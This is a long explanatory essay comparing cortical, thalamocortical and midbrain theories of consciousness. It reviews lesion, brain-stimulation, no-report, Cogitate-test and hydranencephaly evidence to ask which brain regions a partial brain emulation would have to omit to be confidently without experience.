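# Cortical and subcortical theories of consciousness, and what a brain model must leave out to be confidently without experience

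## The question and the parts of the brain it concerns

Neuroscientists disagree about which parts of the brain produce conscious experience. According to cortical theories, experience arises in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. In thalamocortical theories, the cortex can produce experience only through working loops with the thalamus, a structure deep beneath it. According to subcortical theories, the midbrain and upper brainstem, which evolved much earlier, can support a basic kind of experience without any cortex. Cortical theories have dominated for decades. When the philosopher Tim Bayne and the neuroscientist Anil Seth reviewed the field's theories in 2022, they gave the subcortex a single sentence in a sidebar, according to Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* Seth still leans towards the cortex, but he told the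 magazine he wouldn't be "terribly surprised" if the subcortex could support some basic forms of consciousness by itself.

Suppose a laboratory wants to run a partial emulation, a computer model that reproduces one or more brain regions but not the whole brain, and wants to be confident that the model experiences nothing while it runs. If experience comes from the midbrain, a model of only a mouse's visual cortex would experience nothing. If experience comes from the sensory cortex, leaving out the midbrain does not rule out experience. What the laboratory should omit therefore depends on which theory is right, and nobody knows that yet.

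### A short tour of the brain

The cortex makes up about three quarters of the human brain by mass. Its back part, in the occipital, parietal and temporal lobes, handles sight, touch and hearing. Signals from the eyes reach the primary visual cortex at the back of the head and spread from there to areas that respond to more complicated things, such as faces. Some researchers think these sensory areas are the seat of experience and call them the posterior hot zone. The front part, above all the prefrontal cortex, supports planning, decisions and the monitoring of one's own thoughts. Cortical theorists disagree about whether the front or the back matters for consciousness. Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017) argue for the back in *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front or in the Back ...?*

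Most sensory signals pass through the thalamus, in the middle of the brain, on their way to the cortex. The cortex sends signals back, so the two form loops. Researchers have long connected the thalamus with wakefulness, but it may do more than that. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings made inside human brains, describes a study in which volunteers looked at faces so faint that they saw them only some of the time. Electrical activity in part of the thalamus differed between the faces they reported seeing and those they missed.

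The brainstem lies below the thalamus. It joins the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing and heartbeat. Its top section is the midbrain. The superior colliculus, on the roof of the midbrain, receives signals from the eyes and helps turn the eyes and head towards whatever has just moved. The periaqueductal grey lies deeper in, around a narrow channel of fluid. It collects pain signals from the body, dampens them when needed, and drives reactions such as fleeing, freezing and crying out. The brainstem also holds most of the arousal system, the scattered clusters of cells that keep the rest of the brain awake. In *When does consciousness arise?*, Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026) count more than two dozen such clusters and argue that they and the periaqueductal grey together form the minimal architecture for sentience. On their account, the arousal system keeps the creature awake,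 and the periaqueductal grey makes being awake feel good or bad.

Last, the cerebellum, at the back and base of the brain, helps to coordinate movement. Almost nobody thinks it is the seat of experience, although it has about 69 billion neurons and the cortex has only 16 billion. People born without a cerebellum have trouble with movement but can otherwise develop fairly normally. Coppola (2023), in *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness*, complains that brain scans keep finding differences in the cerebellum between conscious and unconscious people, and that researchers tend to bury the result in supplementary files. The complaint is fair, but Coppola also grants that a scan can pick up the side effects of losing consciousness. The people who live without a cerebellum are much harder to explain if consciousness depends on it.

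### Experience, sentience and neural correlates

A system has experience, or phenomenal consciousness, if there is something it is like to be that system. In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) gives the example of a person gripping a cup. The person feels the warmth of the cup but not the tiny adjustments the brain keeps making to the strength of the grip. Much brain activity is unfelt, so a working model of neurons isn't automatically a cause for worry.

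Birch uses "sentience" more narrowly, to mean the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. In principle, a creature could have experience without sentience. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have speculated that the earliest nervous systems had a contentless sort of experience, like static on a television screen. A creature with only this kind of experience would not be sentient unless the static felt pleasant or unpleasant. Birch concentrates on good and bad feeling because it carries most of the ethical weight. A drug that removed the unpleasantness of a pain could be very useful even if the patient could still tell where the pain was, but one that hid only the location would be a poor painkiller.

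Researchers look for experience in the brain by looking for its neural correlates. A neural correlate of consciousness is the smallest set of brain mechanisms that together suffice for an experience, given normal background conditions. A content-specific correlate suffices for one particular experience, such as seeing a face. The full correlate consists of all the content-specific ones.

*What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?* (Chalmers, 2000) uses experiments on monkeys by Nikos Logothetis and colleagues as its main illustration of how the search for a neural correlate works. The researchers trained monkeys to press different bars for different images, then showed each eye a different image at the same time, such as horizontal lines to one eye and vertical lines to the other. People usually see one image for a while and then the other, and the monkeys' bar presses alternated in the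 same way. In the primary visual cortex, many cells for both patterns kept firing whichever pattern the monkey reported. In the inferior temporal cortex, further along the visual pathway, nearly all the active cells were those for the reported pattern. That makes the inferior temporal cortex a better candidate for the content-specific correlate, though Chalmers calls the evidence only suggestive.

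By definition, a correlate suffices for experience only *given normal background conditions*, meaning inside a living, wakeful brain. If the laboratory models a single region, those conditions are missing, so even a perfect map of the correlates in healthy people would leave open whether one of them alone suffices for experience.

### The power cable

Nearly everyone accepts that human experience requires a working brainstem, but they disagree about why. Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, compares the brainstem, as cortical theorists see it, to a computer's power cable. A program stops if the cable is unplugged, but the cable doesn't carry out any of the program's steps. A structure has an enabling role if it only switches experience on in this way, and a constitutive role if its own activity is part of the experience. The Swedish neuroscientist Bjorn Merker,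 the best-known defender of the midbrain account, holds that mechanisms at the top of the brainstem are constitutive. *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* (2025) treats basic arousal, which cortical theorists compare to electricity, as an early form of experience.

Observing damage can't settle this, because experience stops whichever kind of structure fails. *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception* (Freeman, Odegaard and colleagues, 2025) uses pain to illustrate a related problem with brain stimulation. Pain might arise from activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, in the periaqueductal grey, or only when both are active. Signals run between the two in both directions, so stimulating one also changes the other, and a change in the patient's pain doesn't reveal which of them mattered. Freeman and colleagues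 hope that focused ultrasound, which can reach deep structures and either excite or suppress them, will help distinguish these possibilities. Daniel Freeman and his co-author Matthias Michel disagree about where consciousness lies.

This distinction affects how confidently a modeller can rule out experience by leaving out the brainstem or midbrain. If the brainstem only powers the cortex, as a cable powers a laptop, a modeller who omits it but feeds the simulated cortex a steady background input may have replaced it, as a battery replaces the cable. Birch's rule for lab-grown brain tissue treats an artificial brainstem just like a living one. If the brainstem or midbrain is constitutive of experience, however, leaving it out removes part of the experience itself, and extra input to the cortex won't restore it.

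### The range of serious positions

There are so many theories that a laboratory needs a way to decide which ones to worry about. Birch proposes five positions on what sentience requires, ordered from the one on which the fewest animals are sentient to the one on which the most are. He thinks researchers should be able to agree that all five are realistic possibilities, whichever one they favour. The table refers to the neocortex, which is the layered tissue that makes up most of the human cortex.

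| Position | What sentience requires | Some of those who hold it or come close |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Mechanisms found only in primates, for instance in the granular prefrontal cortex | Edmund Rolls; at times Joseph LeDoux |
| R2 | Mechanisms found only in the mammalian neocortex | John Eccles, Stuart Hameroff |
| R3 | The neocortex in mammals, or something that does a similar job in other animals, such as the pallium of birds | Stanislas Dehaene, Hakwan Lau, Victor Lamme |
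| R4 | Subcortical mechanisms centred on the midbrain, in vertebrates only | Merker, Jaak Panksepp and Mark Solms, who are neutral between R4 and R5 |
| R5 | The same midbrain mechanisms, or something that does a similar job, such as the central complex of insects | Andrew Barron and Colin Klein, Ginsburg and Jablonka, Michael Tye |

Antonio Damasio's view falls between R3 and R4 because he stresses both the midbrain and certain parts of the cortex. LeDoux now thinks only the more demanding kinds of consciousness require the primate machinery.

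R3 covers several of the best-known theories. On Dehaene's global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a sudden surge of activity broadcasts it across distant parts of the brain. On Lau's theory, the brain must also monitor its own sensory signals and judge whether they reflect something real. Lamme's recurrent processing theory requires much less. A first sweep of activity runs forward through the visual areas without any experience, and seeing begins when activity passes back from later areas to earlier ones, or sideways within an area. In *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025), where proponents of five theories state their own commitments, Lamme states that such processing is sufficient for experience, without attention, thought or report. A model of the visual cortex could contain these loops and nothing else. Freeman and colleagues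 add that the theory leaves unclear whether activity in the early sensory areas is enough or higher areas must also be involved.

Birch excludes from the range any theory on which sentience needs language, because people who lose their speech through brain injury and later recover can often describe vividly what they went through. He also excludes theories on which a spinal cord is enough for sentience, and theories centred on the cerebellum.

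The order of concern roughly reverses when the range is applied to a brain model instead of an animal. Someone who accepts R5 worries about bees but has no reason to worry about an isolated piece of cortex, while someone who accepts R2 or R3 denies or doubts that bees are sentient but thinks the cortex might be. Birch points out this reversal himself. The range also concerns sentience, whereas Lamme's theory in particular is about seeing, which needn't feel good or bad. Applying the range to experience of any kind therefore stretches it, although the same brain structures are in dispute either way.

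Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory doesn't fit on the list. R1 to R5 concern which brain structures, or equivalents of them, a creature needs, but the theory's strong form requires none. It holds that any system, whatever it is made of, has some experience if its parts affect one another in a sufficiently unified way. On Birch's reading, this would imply that lab-grown kidney tissue has some form of consciousness. He considers the strong form fair to discuss in a seminar but too speculative to guide policy, and its supporters haven't yet offered a theory of good and bad feeling. The weak form is only the claim that human experience depends on the posterior hot zone, because that region is so highly integrated. Birch finds this too thin to place exactly but puts it near R2. Setting the strong form aside is a consequential judgement, because anyone who takes it seriously can declare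 hardly any living tissue free of experience.

### Where to set the bar

Birch calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore. The evidence must also be rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. He does not require sentience to be certain, or even more likely than not.

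A system can fail to be a sentience candidate because clear evidence shows that it has no working forebrain (the cortex, the thalamus and their neighbours), no working midbrain, and nothing that does the job of either. Birch's example is a brain-dead patient. A system can also fail because there is almost no evidence either way. In December 2023, Birch denied that large language models were candidates, mainly because nobody had solid tests for them, and he said explicitly that this did not assure us that they felt nothing. A laboratory that wants to be confident that a system has no experience therefore needs positive grounds for thinking so, which the label "not a sentience candidate" does not by itself provide.

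A model therefore counts as confidently without experience if there is no real chance that it has experience under any serious account of consciousness. This standard is deliberately weaker than proof, because no model could pass if experience had to be ruled out conclusively. A model of the visual cortex can't pass on the same grounds as the brain-dead patient, since the visual cortex is part of the forebrain, so it has to pass under each account separately.

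The bar rules out any experience at all, while Birch's term covers only good or bad feeling. A model could therefore fail to meet the bar and still be incapable of suffering. For example, it might see a patch of light without the experience feeling good or bad. Many ethicists would find that much less troubling than a model in pain. The stricter standard still makes sense for a laboratory that wants confidence, because philosophers don't agree on what makes an experience feel good or bad, and nobody can yet guarantee that a model that sees has no such feelings.

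All of this comes from work on living brains. Applying it to software requires assuming that running the right process is enough for experience, whatever the process runs on, a view philosophers call computational functionalism. In Mudrik and colleagues' comparison, proponents of the global workspace, recurrent processing and higher-order theories (which include Lau's) all list functionalism among their commitments. According to the entry for integrated information theory, experience is not a computation. Birch would treat a neuron-by-neuron copy of a mouse brain as a sentience candidate if it behaved as a mouse does, but he concedes that sentience might depend on details too small for the copy to include. Functionalism is the cautious assumption for a laboratory deciding what to leave out, because if it's false, no program has experience merely by running the right process, and leaving out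 a midbrain or a feedback loop adds no safety.

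## Damaged and stimulated posterior cortex: the evidence for a hot zone

The neuroscientists Christof Koch, Marcello Massimini, Melanie Boly and Giulio Tononi hold that human experience depends mainly on the posterior hot zone, the sensory areas at the back of the cortex. In their view, the frontal lobes plan, decide and report, and the brainstem keeps the cortex excitable, but neither contributes much to what a person sees or hears. If they are right, anyone who models the visual cortex is modeling some of the tissue most closely tied to experience.

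### What damage takes away

Damage to a small part of the posterior cortex can remove one aspect of experience and leave the rest. People with damage to the colour areas, on the underside of the brain where the occipital and temporal lobes meet, may see the world in shades of grey although their eyes still respond normally to colour. In 1983 Josef Zihl and colleagues described a woman who had lost the motion areas on both sides of her brain and could no longer see things move. Tea looked frozen as she poured it, and cars that had seemed far away were suddenly very near when she wanted to cross the road. People with damage to the face areas can often still make out eyes, a nose and a mouth, but they no longer recognise their own family by sight.

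Similar losses occur in dreams. In the 1990s Mark Solms, who now defends a midbrain theory of consciousness, collected cases of patients whose waking vision had lost colour, movement or faces and whose dreams lacked them too. A dreamer's eyes are shut, so the damage can't simply be blocking a signal from the eye. This is good evidence that the damaged areas supply the contents of visual experience, but weaker evidence that the experience happens there. Someone who thinks the frontal lobes make contents conscious would expect the same loss, because without a colour signal the frontal lobes would have no colour content to make conscious.

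Experience that survives without frontal lobes would be evidence against such a view, but the two sides disagree about whether any patient shows this. Supporters of the hot zone point to a man who had large parts of both frontal lobes surgically removed and still behaved emotionally in ways that people who knew him recognised. Critics answer that the surgeon left some of the prefrontal cortex in place. They cite another patient, filmed after damage to the upper prefrontal cortex on both sides, whose experience they consider impaired because the patient shows so little will or purpose. Coppola points out that this patient obeys more than one command during the short film, which by clinical standards indicates at least minimal consciousness. Coppola thinks "abulia", a lack of will, describes the patient better.

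Coppola also discusses an eight-year-old who grew up with almost no frontal lobes. The child had trouble with attention and abstract thought, but emotion, language and memory were fairly normal. That is hard to explain if all experience needs a prefrontal cortex, though other regions may take over some frontal functions when a brain develops without frontal lobes. In one experiment, 15 patients with less extensive frontal damage could still detect images that the experimenters flashed and then masked with another image, but they needed easier viewing conditions than healthy people did.

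### What patients report when surgeons stimulate the cortex

Before removing brain tissue that causes epileptic seizures, doctors often pass a weak current through different parts of the awake patient's cortex to find out which areas the surgeon must spare. *A little history goes a long way* recounts how earlier physiologists stimulated the brains of monkeys and could only guess what the animals felt. When Wilder Penfield stimulated his patients' brains in the 1930s and 1940s, they could tell him what they felt.

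In *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation*, Fox, Baek and colleagues (2020) analysed ten years of such sessions at Stanford, covering 1,537 sites in 67 patients. At each site a neurologist raised the current until the patient noticed something or the current reached its safe limit. Patients reported an effect in only 11 of 116 sham trials with no current, so they were not just reporting effects to please the doctor.

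Patients noticed a change at 37 per cent of the real sites. In the visual network, 52 per cent of sites produced an effect, and nearly nine in ten of those effects were visual. One patient saw a blue and silver star, and another saw a white-silver flashing light. Effects occurred at 32 per cent of sites in the frontoparietal network, which includes much of the lateral prefrontal cortex, and at 21 per cent in the default network, which includes the medial prefrontal cortex. Patients noticed no effect from stimulation at the very front of the brain.

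The pattern runs from areas that deal directly with the senses and muscles to areas that deal with more abstract matters, not really from back to front, so it supports the hot zone less strongly than it seems to. The highest rate, 55 per cent, came from the somatomotor network, part of which lies in the frontal lobes. The default network also includes the posterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain towards the back, which hot-zone theorists usually count as part of their region. If a lack of response to stimulation counts against the prefrontal cortex, it should count against the posterior cingulate too.

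Fox and colleagues suggest an explanation for the lack of reported effects that is compatible with both areas contributing to experience. Neighbouring cells in the visual cortex respond to similar things, so a local current excites cells that would normally fire together, for instance in response to a flash in one part of the visual field. In association areas, neighbouring cells respond to many different mixtures of things, and the current also dissipates along their long-distance connections. A pulse that directly affects about half a million cells may be too small and too indiscriminate to change anything the patient would notice.

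Whether silence in the prefrontal cortex matters also depends on the details of the frontal theories. In Mudrik and colleagues' comparison, Stanislas Dehaene describes the global workspace as a system of neurons with long connections, spread over the parietal and prefrontal cortex. He complains that people often mistake this for a theory about the prefrontal cortex alone, but he does say that anything a person is conscious of should be represented there as well as in other areas. On higher-order theories, a sensory signal becomes conscious only when the brain also represents that signal. In one version, the prefrontal cortex copies the signal's content in full. In another, it holds only a pointer to the signal and an estimate of how reliable it is.

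Raccah, Block and Fox (2021), in *Does the Prefrontal Cortex Play an Essential Role in Consciousness?*, argue that on any of these versions, a current in the prefrontal cortex should disturb what the patient is perceiving at that moment. If the patient is looking at the doctor, the doctor's face should warp or drop out of awareness. They found almost no such effects. They found only five published studies in which stimulating the lateral prefrontal cortex, the part that matters most to the theories, had effects other than movement. Most of those effects were thoughts or hallucinations unrelated to the room, such as a church and a castle. One patient did see the doctor's face change, but had already seen faces while looking at the doctor's coat. By contrast, stimulating the face areas of the temporal lobe regularly makes the faces of staff at the bedside look distorted.

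Raccah and colleagues admit that patients might miss subtle changes or be daydreaming during stimulation. They also found that stimulating two parts of the prefrontal cortex does have effects. In one study of 172 sites in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, 17 per cent of sites produced an effect, including smells, tastes and occasionally only an emotion, such as sadness. Stimulating the anterior cingulate cortex made two patients feel determined in the face of trouble, and one compared the feeling to driving into a storm. *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex* cites the same research as support for a prefrontal role in consciousness. Raccah and colleagues think these emotional effects favour neither the workspace nor the hot zone, though they may fit higher-order accounts of emotion.

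These emotional effects bear on the distinction between experience and sentience. The evidence for a hot zone mostly concerns sight and hearing, so even if seeing depends only on the back of the cortex, feeling good or bad may also depend on other parts of the brain.

### Experiments without a report

Researchers also run Logothetis's experiment on people, showing each eye a different image. If volunteers press a button to show which image they currently see, the brain activity that goes with seeing is mixed with the activity that goes with deciding and pressing. In a no-report experiment, researchers find out what the volunteer sees in some other way.

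Stefan Frässle and colleagues used eye movements and pupil size to infer which image a person saw. If the two images drift in different directions, the eyes tend to follow the one the person sees, and if one image is brighter, the pupils change size when it takes over. The researchers checked these signs against button presses, then let the volunteers simply watch. When people reported what they saw, brain scans showed frontal, parietal and occipital activity during switches between images. Without the reports, the frontal activity largely disappeared, while the occipital and parietal activity remained.

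That result helped turn many researchers away from the frontal lobes, but a scanner can easily miss a signal carried by a small group of cells. According to *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, electrodes in monkeys have picked up clear prefrontal signals in no-report experiments, where scans and scalp recordings of people had not. People with no task may also pay less attention and so see less. But the philosopher Ned Block has argued that a viewer who needn't report an image may still think about it, so a frontal signal that remains without reporting might come from thinking instead of seeing.

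Studying sleepers is another way to remove the task. Francesca Siclari, Tononi and colleagues (2017) repeatedly woke people and asked whether anything had been going through their minds. People woken from the same stage of sleep sometimes report a dream and sometimes nothing, so the researchers could compare experience with its absence while the general state of the brain stayed much the same. Before reports of experience, there was less slow, sleep-like activity in a posterior region that largely matches the hot zone. Fast activity in particular areas accompanied particular contents, such as faces or speech. More thought-like dreams accompanied activity further forward, which suggests that the hot zone accounts for perceptual experience better than for thinking.

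These findings may be less secure than they look. In *The Dream Catcher experiment* (2020), William Wong and colleagues gave sleep recordings to analysts who did not know which ones had come before a dream report. The analysts could not distinguish those recordings from the others.

### The Cogitate test

In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of the workspace theory and Tononi's integrated information theory in *Nature*. Supporters of both theories helped design the test and committed to predictions in advance, and laboratories that favoured neither theory collected the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They pressed a button only for occasional targets, so most images needed no response. The consortium recorded 120 participants with functional MRI, 102 with magnetoencephalography,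 which picks up the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, and 34, all epilepsy patients, with electrodes inside the skull.

| Question | Workspace prediction | Integrated information prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which areas carry information about the image? | The prefrontal cortex as well as sensory areas | The posterior cortex, with nothing gained by adding prefrontal signals | Both carried its category; only posterior areas clearly carried the direction it faced |
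| How long does the signal last? | A burst when the image appears and another when it vanishes | As long as the image is visible | Posterior signals lasted; the prefrontal cortex showed a burst at the start and almost nothing at the end |
| Which areas synchronise? | Prefrontal and sensory areas, briefly | Early and later visual areas, for as long as the image is visible | Some brief synchrony between frontal and visual areas; no lasting synchrony within the posterior cortex |

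The results were a problem for both theories. The missing burst at the end was a serious failure for the workspace theory, because it holds that a person who notices an image vanish has a new conscious content to broadcast. Its supporters can more easily explain the result about the direction a face was turned. Dehaene holds that people are conscious only of what they attend to, and the task gave participants no reason to attend to direction.

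The lack of lasting synchrony was just as much a problem for integrated information theory, according to which the unity of an experience depends on how the areas supporting it are connected. Its supporters can point out that surgeons place electrodes where they suspect epilepsy, so the recordings covered the early visual areas only sparsely.

The lasting posterior signals do not establish that experience arises in the hot zone, because participants could see every image clearly, which left no unseen images for comparison. Cells in the retina also stay active for as long as an image is in view, yet hardly anyone thinks that seeing happens there. The test therefore provided more evidence against two theories than about where experience occurs.

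### Recordings from inside the skull

The 2026 review that reported the thalamic response to faint faces covers 37 papers based on electrodes inside human brains. One of the reviewers' own experiments, with 29 patients, comes closest to separating seeing from reporting. Patients pressed a button whenever they saw a very faint face, and the researchers trained a computer program to tell from the brain activity whether a patient had seen the face. The researchers then ran the program on recordings from patients who only watched faces shown at two strengths. It could distinguish stronger from weaker faces using activity in the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, but not in the parietal or frontal cortex. The researchers don't conclude from this that the frontal cortex is irrelevant, because an electrode that averages over a large population of cells may miss a few that matter,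 and a separate experiment found single cells in one patient's parietal cortex that responded to the strength of a vibration even without a report.

Other results weaken the case for the visual areas. In one experiment, patients saw blurred pictures more easily if they had seen a clear version beforehand. Making the picture clearer raised activity in six of the seven category-selective recording sites in the higher visual cortex, but prior exposure raised it in none. If these areas produced the experience, their activity should have risen whenever the patients saw more. The researchers concluded that the areas only prepare the way for experience. The review offers another reading, that seeing the clear version changed what patients were willing to report but not what they experienced.

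One team recorded stronger activity in the prefrontal cortex for faint patterns that patients reported seeing than for those they missed, even though the patients had to wait 650 milliseconds before they could prepare an answer. The delay rules out movement preparation as the explanation, but the activity could still reflect the decision about what to report. Block, in *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?*, notes that recordings from the prefrontal cortex tend to reveal high-level features of an image, such as its category, rather than low-level ones. They also tend to reveal them only briefly, even when the person continues to see the image. This is evidence against the idea that the prefrontal cortex holds a full copy of what we see, but much weaker evidence against the pointer version of the higher-order theory, because a pointer needn't resemble what it points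 to.

Workspace theorists also stress speed. *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex* notes that cells in the frontal eye fields, a frontal area that helps direct the gaze, fire within about 50 to 60 milliseconds of an image appearing, well before people are thought to become conscious of it at around 300 milliseconds. But directing the gaze requires fast signals whether or not the area contributes to experience. A study of rats, *Inactivation of Prefrontal Cortex Delays Emergence From Sevoflurane Anesthesia*, found that the prefrontal cortex plays a causal role in waking up, but found no such role for the parietal cortex. Hot-zone theorists can accept this, since a structure that helps wake the brain may only enable experience.

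According to the review, lasting visual contents probably sit in the posterior cortex, while brief frontal signals may help select among them. The review leaves open the possibility that visual, parietal and prefrontal areas are all constitutive of experience. That seems about right. The evidence for posterior areas is better, but much of the evidence against the frontal lobes consists of null results from coarse methods.

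### Does the primary visual cortex belong to the hot zone?

In 1995 Francis Crick and Koch argued that people are not aware of activity in the primary visual cortex. They thought visual awareness exists to inform the parts at the front of the brain that plan voluntary action, and in monkeys the primary visual cortex has no direct connections to those parts. Koch has since given up the idea that seeing depends on the frontal lobes, so he can no longer rely much on this argument.

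Experiments have provided better evidence. In the monkeys described earlier, most cells in the primary visual cortex kept following the image in front of the eye instead of the one the monkey reported. In people, a scan of this area can reveal a pattern's tilt even when the viewer cannot guess it. Some patients with an intact primary visual cortex but damage to the areas just beyond it are blind in a quarter of their visual field. Other patients have lost the primary visual cortex but can still see flashes of light when they receive magnetic pulses over the parietal lobe. Koch and his co-authors therefore doubt that the primary visual cortex contributes directly to the experience of the visual features that researchers have tested. They make an exception for features that nobody has tested properly, such as fine spatial layout, brightness and detailed contours.

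Tononi now relies heavily on that exception. In 2019 Andrew Haun and Tononi argued that space feels extended because of grids of neurons in which each cell connects mainly to its neighbours. Such grids are typical of the early visual areas, where cells are arranged like the points in the visual field to which they respond. On this account, the early areas would give visual experience its spatial extent, and later areas would add the faces and objects. Proponents of integrated information theory therefore predicted lasting synchrony between early and later visual areas in the Cogitate test, and its absence counted against the theory. One finding in the 2026 review fits their account better. Recording sites whose activity lasted as long as the image were common in the early visual cortex and rare further forward, in the inferior temporal cortex.

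The primary visual cortex also receives feedback from later areas. In monkeys, its first response to a figure on a patterned background was the same whether or not the animal noticed the figure. A later response, which depends on this feedback, appeared only when the animal noticed the figure, and it disappeared under light anaesthesia. According to Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, seeing consists of such exchanges between areas.

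A laboratory therefore can't assume that a model of the primary visual cortex falls outside the hot zone. Crick and Koch could reasonably have been read that way in 1995, but two of the theories that locate experience at the back of the brain now give this area a role in it.

### From a correlate to an isolated part

A neural correlate is sufficient for an experience only given normal background conditions. So even if researchers proved that activity in some area X is sufficient for seeing colour, it wouldn't follow that X would see colour if someone kept it alive in a dish or ran an accurate model of it on a computer.

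All the evidence in this section comes from people and animals whose brains were mostly intact. At most, it could establish that a person sees colour when X is active and the rest of the brain, including the brainstem, the thalamus and the other cortical areas, is working. The conclusion about the dish requires the much stronger claim that a system sees colour whenever X is active, whatever has happened to the rest of the brain. None of these experiments tested that claim, because none of them removed the rest of the brain.

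Pressing gently on a closed eye makes people see patches of light. Pressure on the retina is therefore sufficient for an experience of light in a working brain, but almost nobody infers that a retina in a dish would see light if someone pressed it. The case of the patient who saw a blue and silver star when the current came on is similar, because the patient was awake and the stimulated cells could pass signals to the rest of the brain, including whatever parts produced the report. In discussing what a neural correlate is, David Chalmers likewise noted that hardly anyone supposes the inferior temporal cortex would be conscious if it were cut out and kept in a jar.

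The inference works if we add the premise that everything in C is only enabling, like the power cable. X would then need only a substitute for the power. Koch and his co-authors accept part of this premise, since they treat the brainstem's arousal signals as a background condition. They have suggested that experience may not require even those signals if the right areas of cortex are active enough on their own. They needn't accept the premise for a single colour area, because on Tononi's theory the colour in an experience depends on the whole structure that area belongs to. But they would have to take the possibility seriously for a large piece of posterior cortex. A workspace theorist would reject the premise because C includes the workspace, and Bjorn Merker would too, because C includes the midbrain.

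The failed inference should not reassure a modeller either. Nobody has shown whether an isolated X would see colour, and a model of X has to meet the bar under accounts on which the extra premise is true. Evidence about the premise has to come from brains missing part of C. One such case, the child with almost no frontal lobes, suggests that experience in general doesn't require most of the frontal cortex, though that child still had a thalamus, a midbrain and a brainstem.

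## Children and animals without a cortex: the evidence for the midbrain

A few children grow up with almost no cerebral cortex, a condition called hydranencephaly. In most cases the cortex lost its blood supply before birth, and a thin sac of fluid fills the space inside a normally shaped skull. Pavone, Praticò and colleagues (2014), in *Hydranencephaly*, put the condition's frequency at about one in 5,000 continuing pregnancies, although most affected children die before birth. The thalamus, midbrain, lower brainstem and cerebellum usually survive, as do the basal ganglia, deep clusters of cells that help to select movements.

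The most likely cause of hydranencephaly is a blockage of the carotid arteries, which supply most of the cortex but not the brainstem. *Hydranencephaly in Neonate With Prenatal Exposure to Alcohol During Pregnancy* describes how Myers produced the condition in monkey fetuses by tying off their carotid arteries and jugular veins, then returning the fetuses to the womb. Earlier operations caused worse damage. In children, the arteries at the back of the brain usually stay open, so small pieces of cortex often remain, most commonly in the occipital lobe.

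Newborns with hydranencephaly can suck, swallow and move their limbs, and some parents learn of the condition only months later. Many of the children live much longer than doctors used to expect. Aleman and Merker (2014), in *Consciousness without cortex*, traced 357 people with the diagnosis, the oldest of whom was 35. Doctors have routinely classed such children as vegetative, meaning awake but aware of nothing, largely because they lack the cortex, which is supposed to produce awareness. If that classification is wrong, experience can occur without most of the structures that cortical theories rely on.

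### What the children do

In *Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children* (1999), the neurologist Alan Shewmon and two colleagues described four children with hydranencephaly, all of whom had small remnants of cortex. Neurologists had been certain that each child would remain vegetative, but the children's families had raised them as normally as they could. According to Coppola's summary, the children played with toys and could tell them apart, preferred some kinds of music, and became anxious around strangers. They seemed to understand that an object still exists when it is out of sight. Shewmon's group argued that the usual prognosis can be self-fulfilling, because a child whom everyone believes to be unaware gets little of the attention that children need to develop.

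Bjorn Merker, whose midbrain theory was discussed earlier, joined an online support group for parents and read more than 26,000 of their messages. In October 2004 he spent a week at Disney World with five of the families. The children were between ten months and five years old and, according to Bower's *Consciousness in the Raw*, were missing roughly 80 per cent of their brains. Merker's *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* describes children who smiled, laughed, fussed and arched their backs in ways that fitted what was happening around them. In play, a familiar adult could take them from smiling to giggling to great excitement. Some kicked at trinkets hanging in a frame, apparently to make a noise.

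Some of the children had absence seizures, in which a person goes blank for a few seconds and then carries on. Parents could easily tell when their child was "back". Merker considers this strong evidence that the children were conscious, since a child can't lose consciousness without having had it. But a lapse in responsiveness would look the same to an observer whether or not any experience stopped too.

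Barb Aleman, who founded the support group, then ran a survey of 108 caregivers. About 90 of them answered each question.

| What the survey asked about the child | Caregivers answering yes |
|---|---|
| Feels pain | 96% |
| Can hear | 93% |
| Smiles | 89% |
| Recognises certain voices | 88% |
| Knows family members from strangers | 83% |
| Is aware of the surroundings | 81% |
| Understands what people say | 38% |
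| Can see | 31% (another 39% said "sometimes") |
| Activates switches purposefully | 31% |
| Reaches for objects | 26% |
| Uses any words meaningfully | 14% |
| Has ever turned to, touched or rubbed a part of the body that hurt | 9% |

Asked about the child's usual mood, 58 of 98 caregivers chose "happy", 25 "quiet" and 13 "irritable".

Almost every caregiver believed the child felt pain, yet hardly any reported seeing the child attend to the place that hurt. Most of these children have severe movement problems, which may be the whole explanation. Or they may feel pain as something bad without feeling it anywhere in particular. If so, they would still have the part of pain that Birch considers ethically most important.

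In January 2013, doctors in Catania saw a three-year-old girl whose scan showed no cerebral hemispheres. Pavone and colleagues report severe developmental delay, stiff limbs, seizures that drugs did not control, and slow, nearly flat electrical activity at the scalp. Her brainstem responded normally to sound. What is known of her emotional life comes from clinicians who later spoke to Coppola. One said that she "definitely felt emotions". By their account, in 2019 she was still alive, recognised her mother's voice, laughed and cried, and played with her mother in a way that seemed partly intentional. Her scan is the clearest of these children's, but her behavioural record is among the thinnest because it consists of recollections rather than test results.

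### Animals without a cortex

Experimenters have removed the cortex from animals for more than a century, and rats cope best. According to Merker, a casual visitor would notice nothing wrong with recovered decorticate rats in an ordinary cage. They climb, swim, groom, play and mate, and females can raise their pups, though less well than mothers with a cortex. The rats have more trouble with hoarding, skilled movements and complicated learning.

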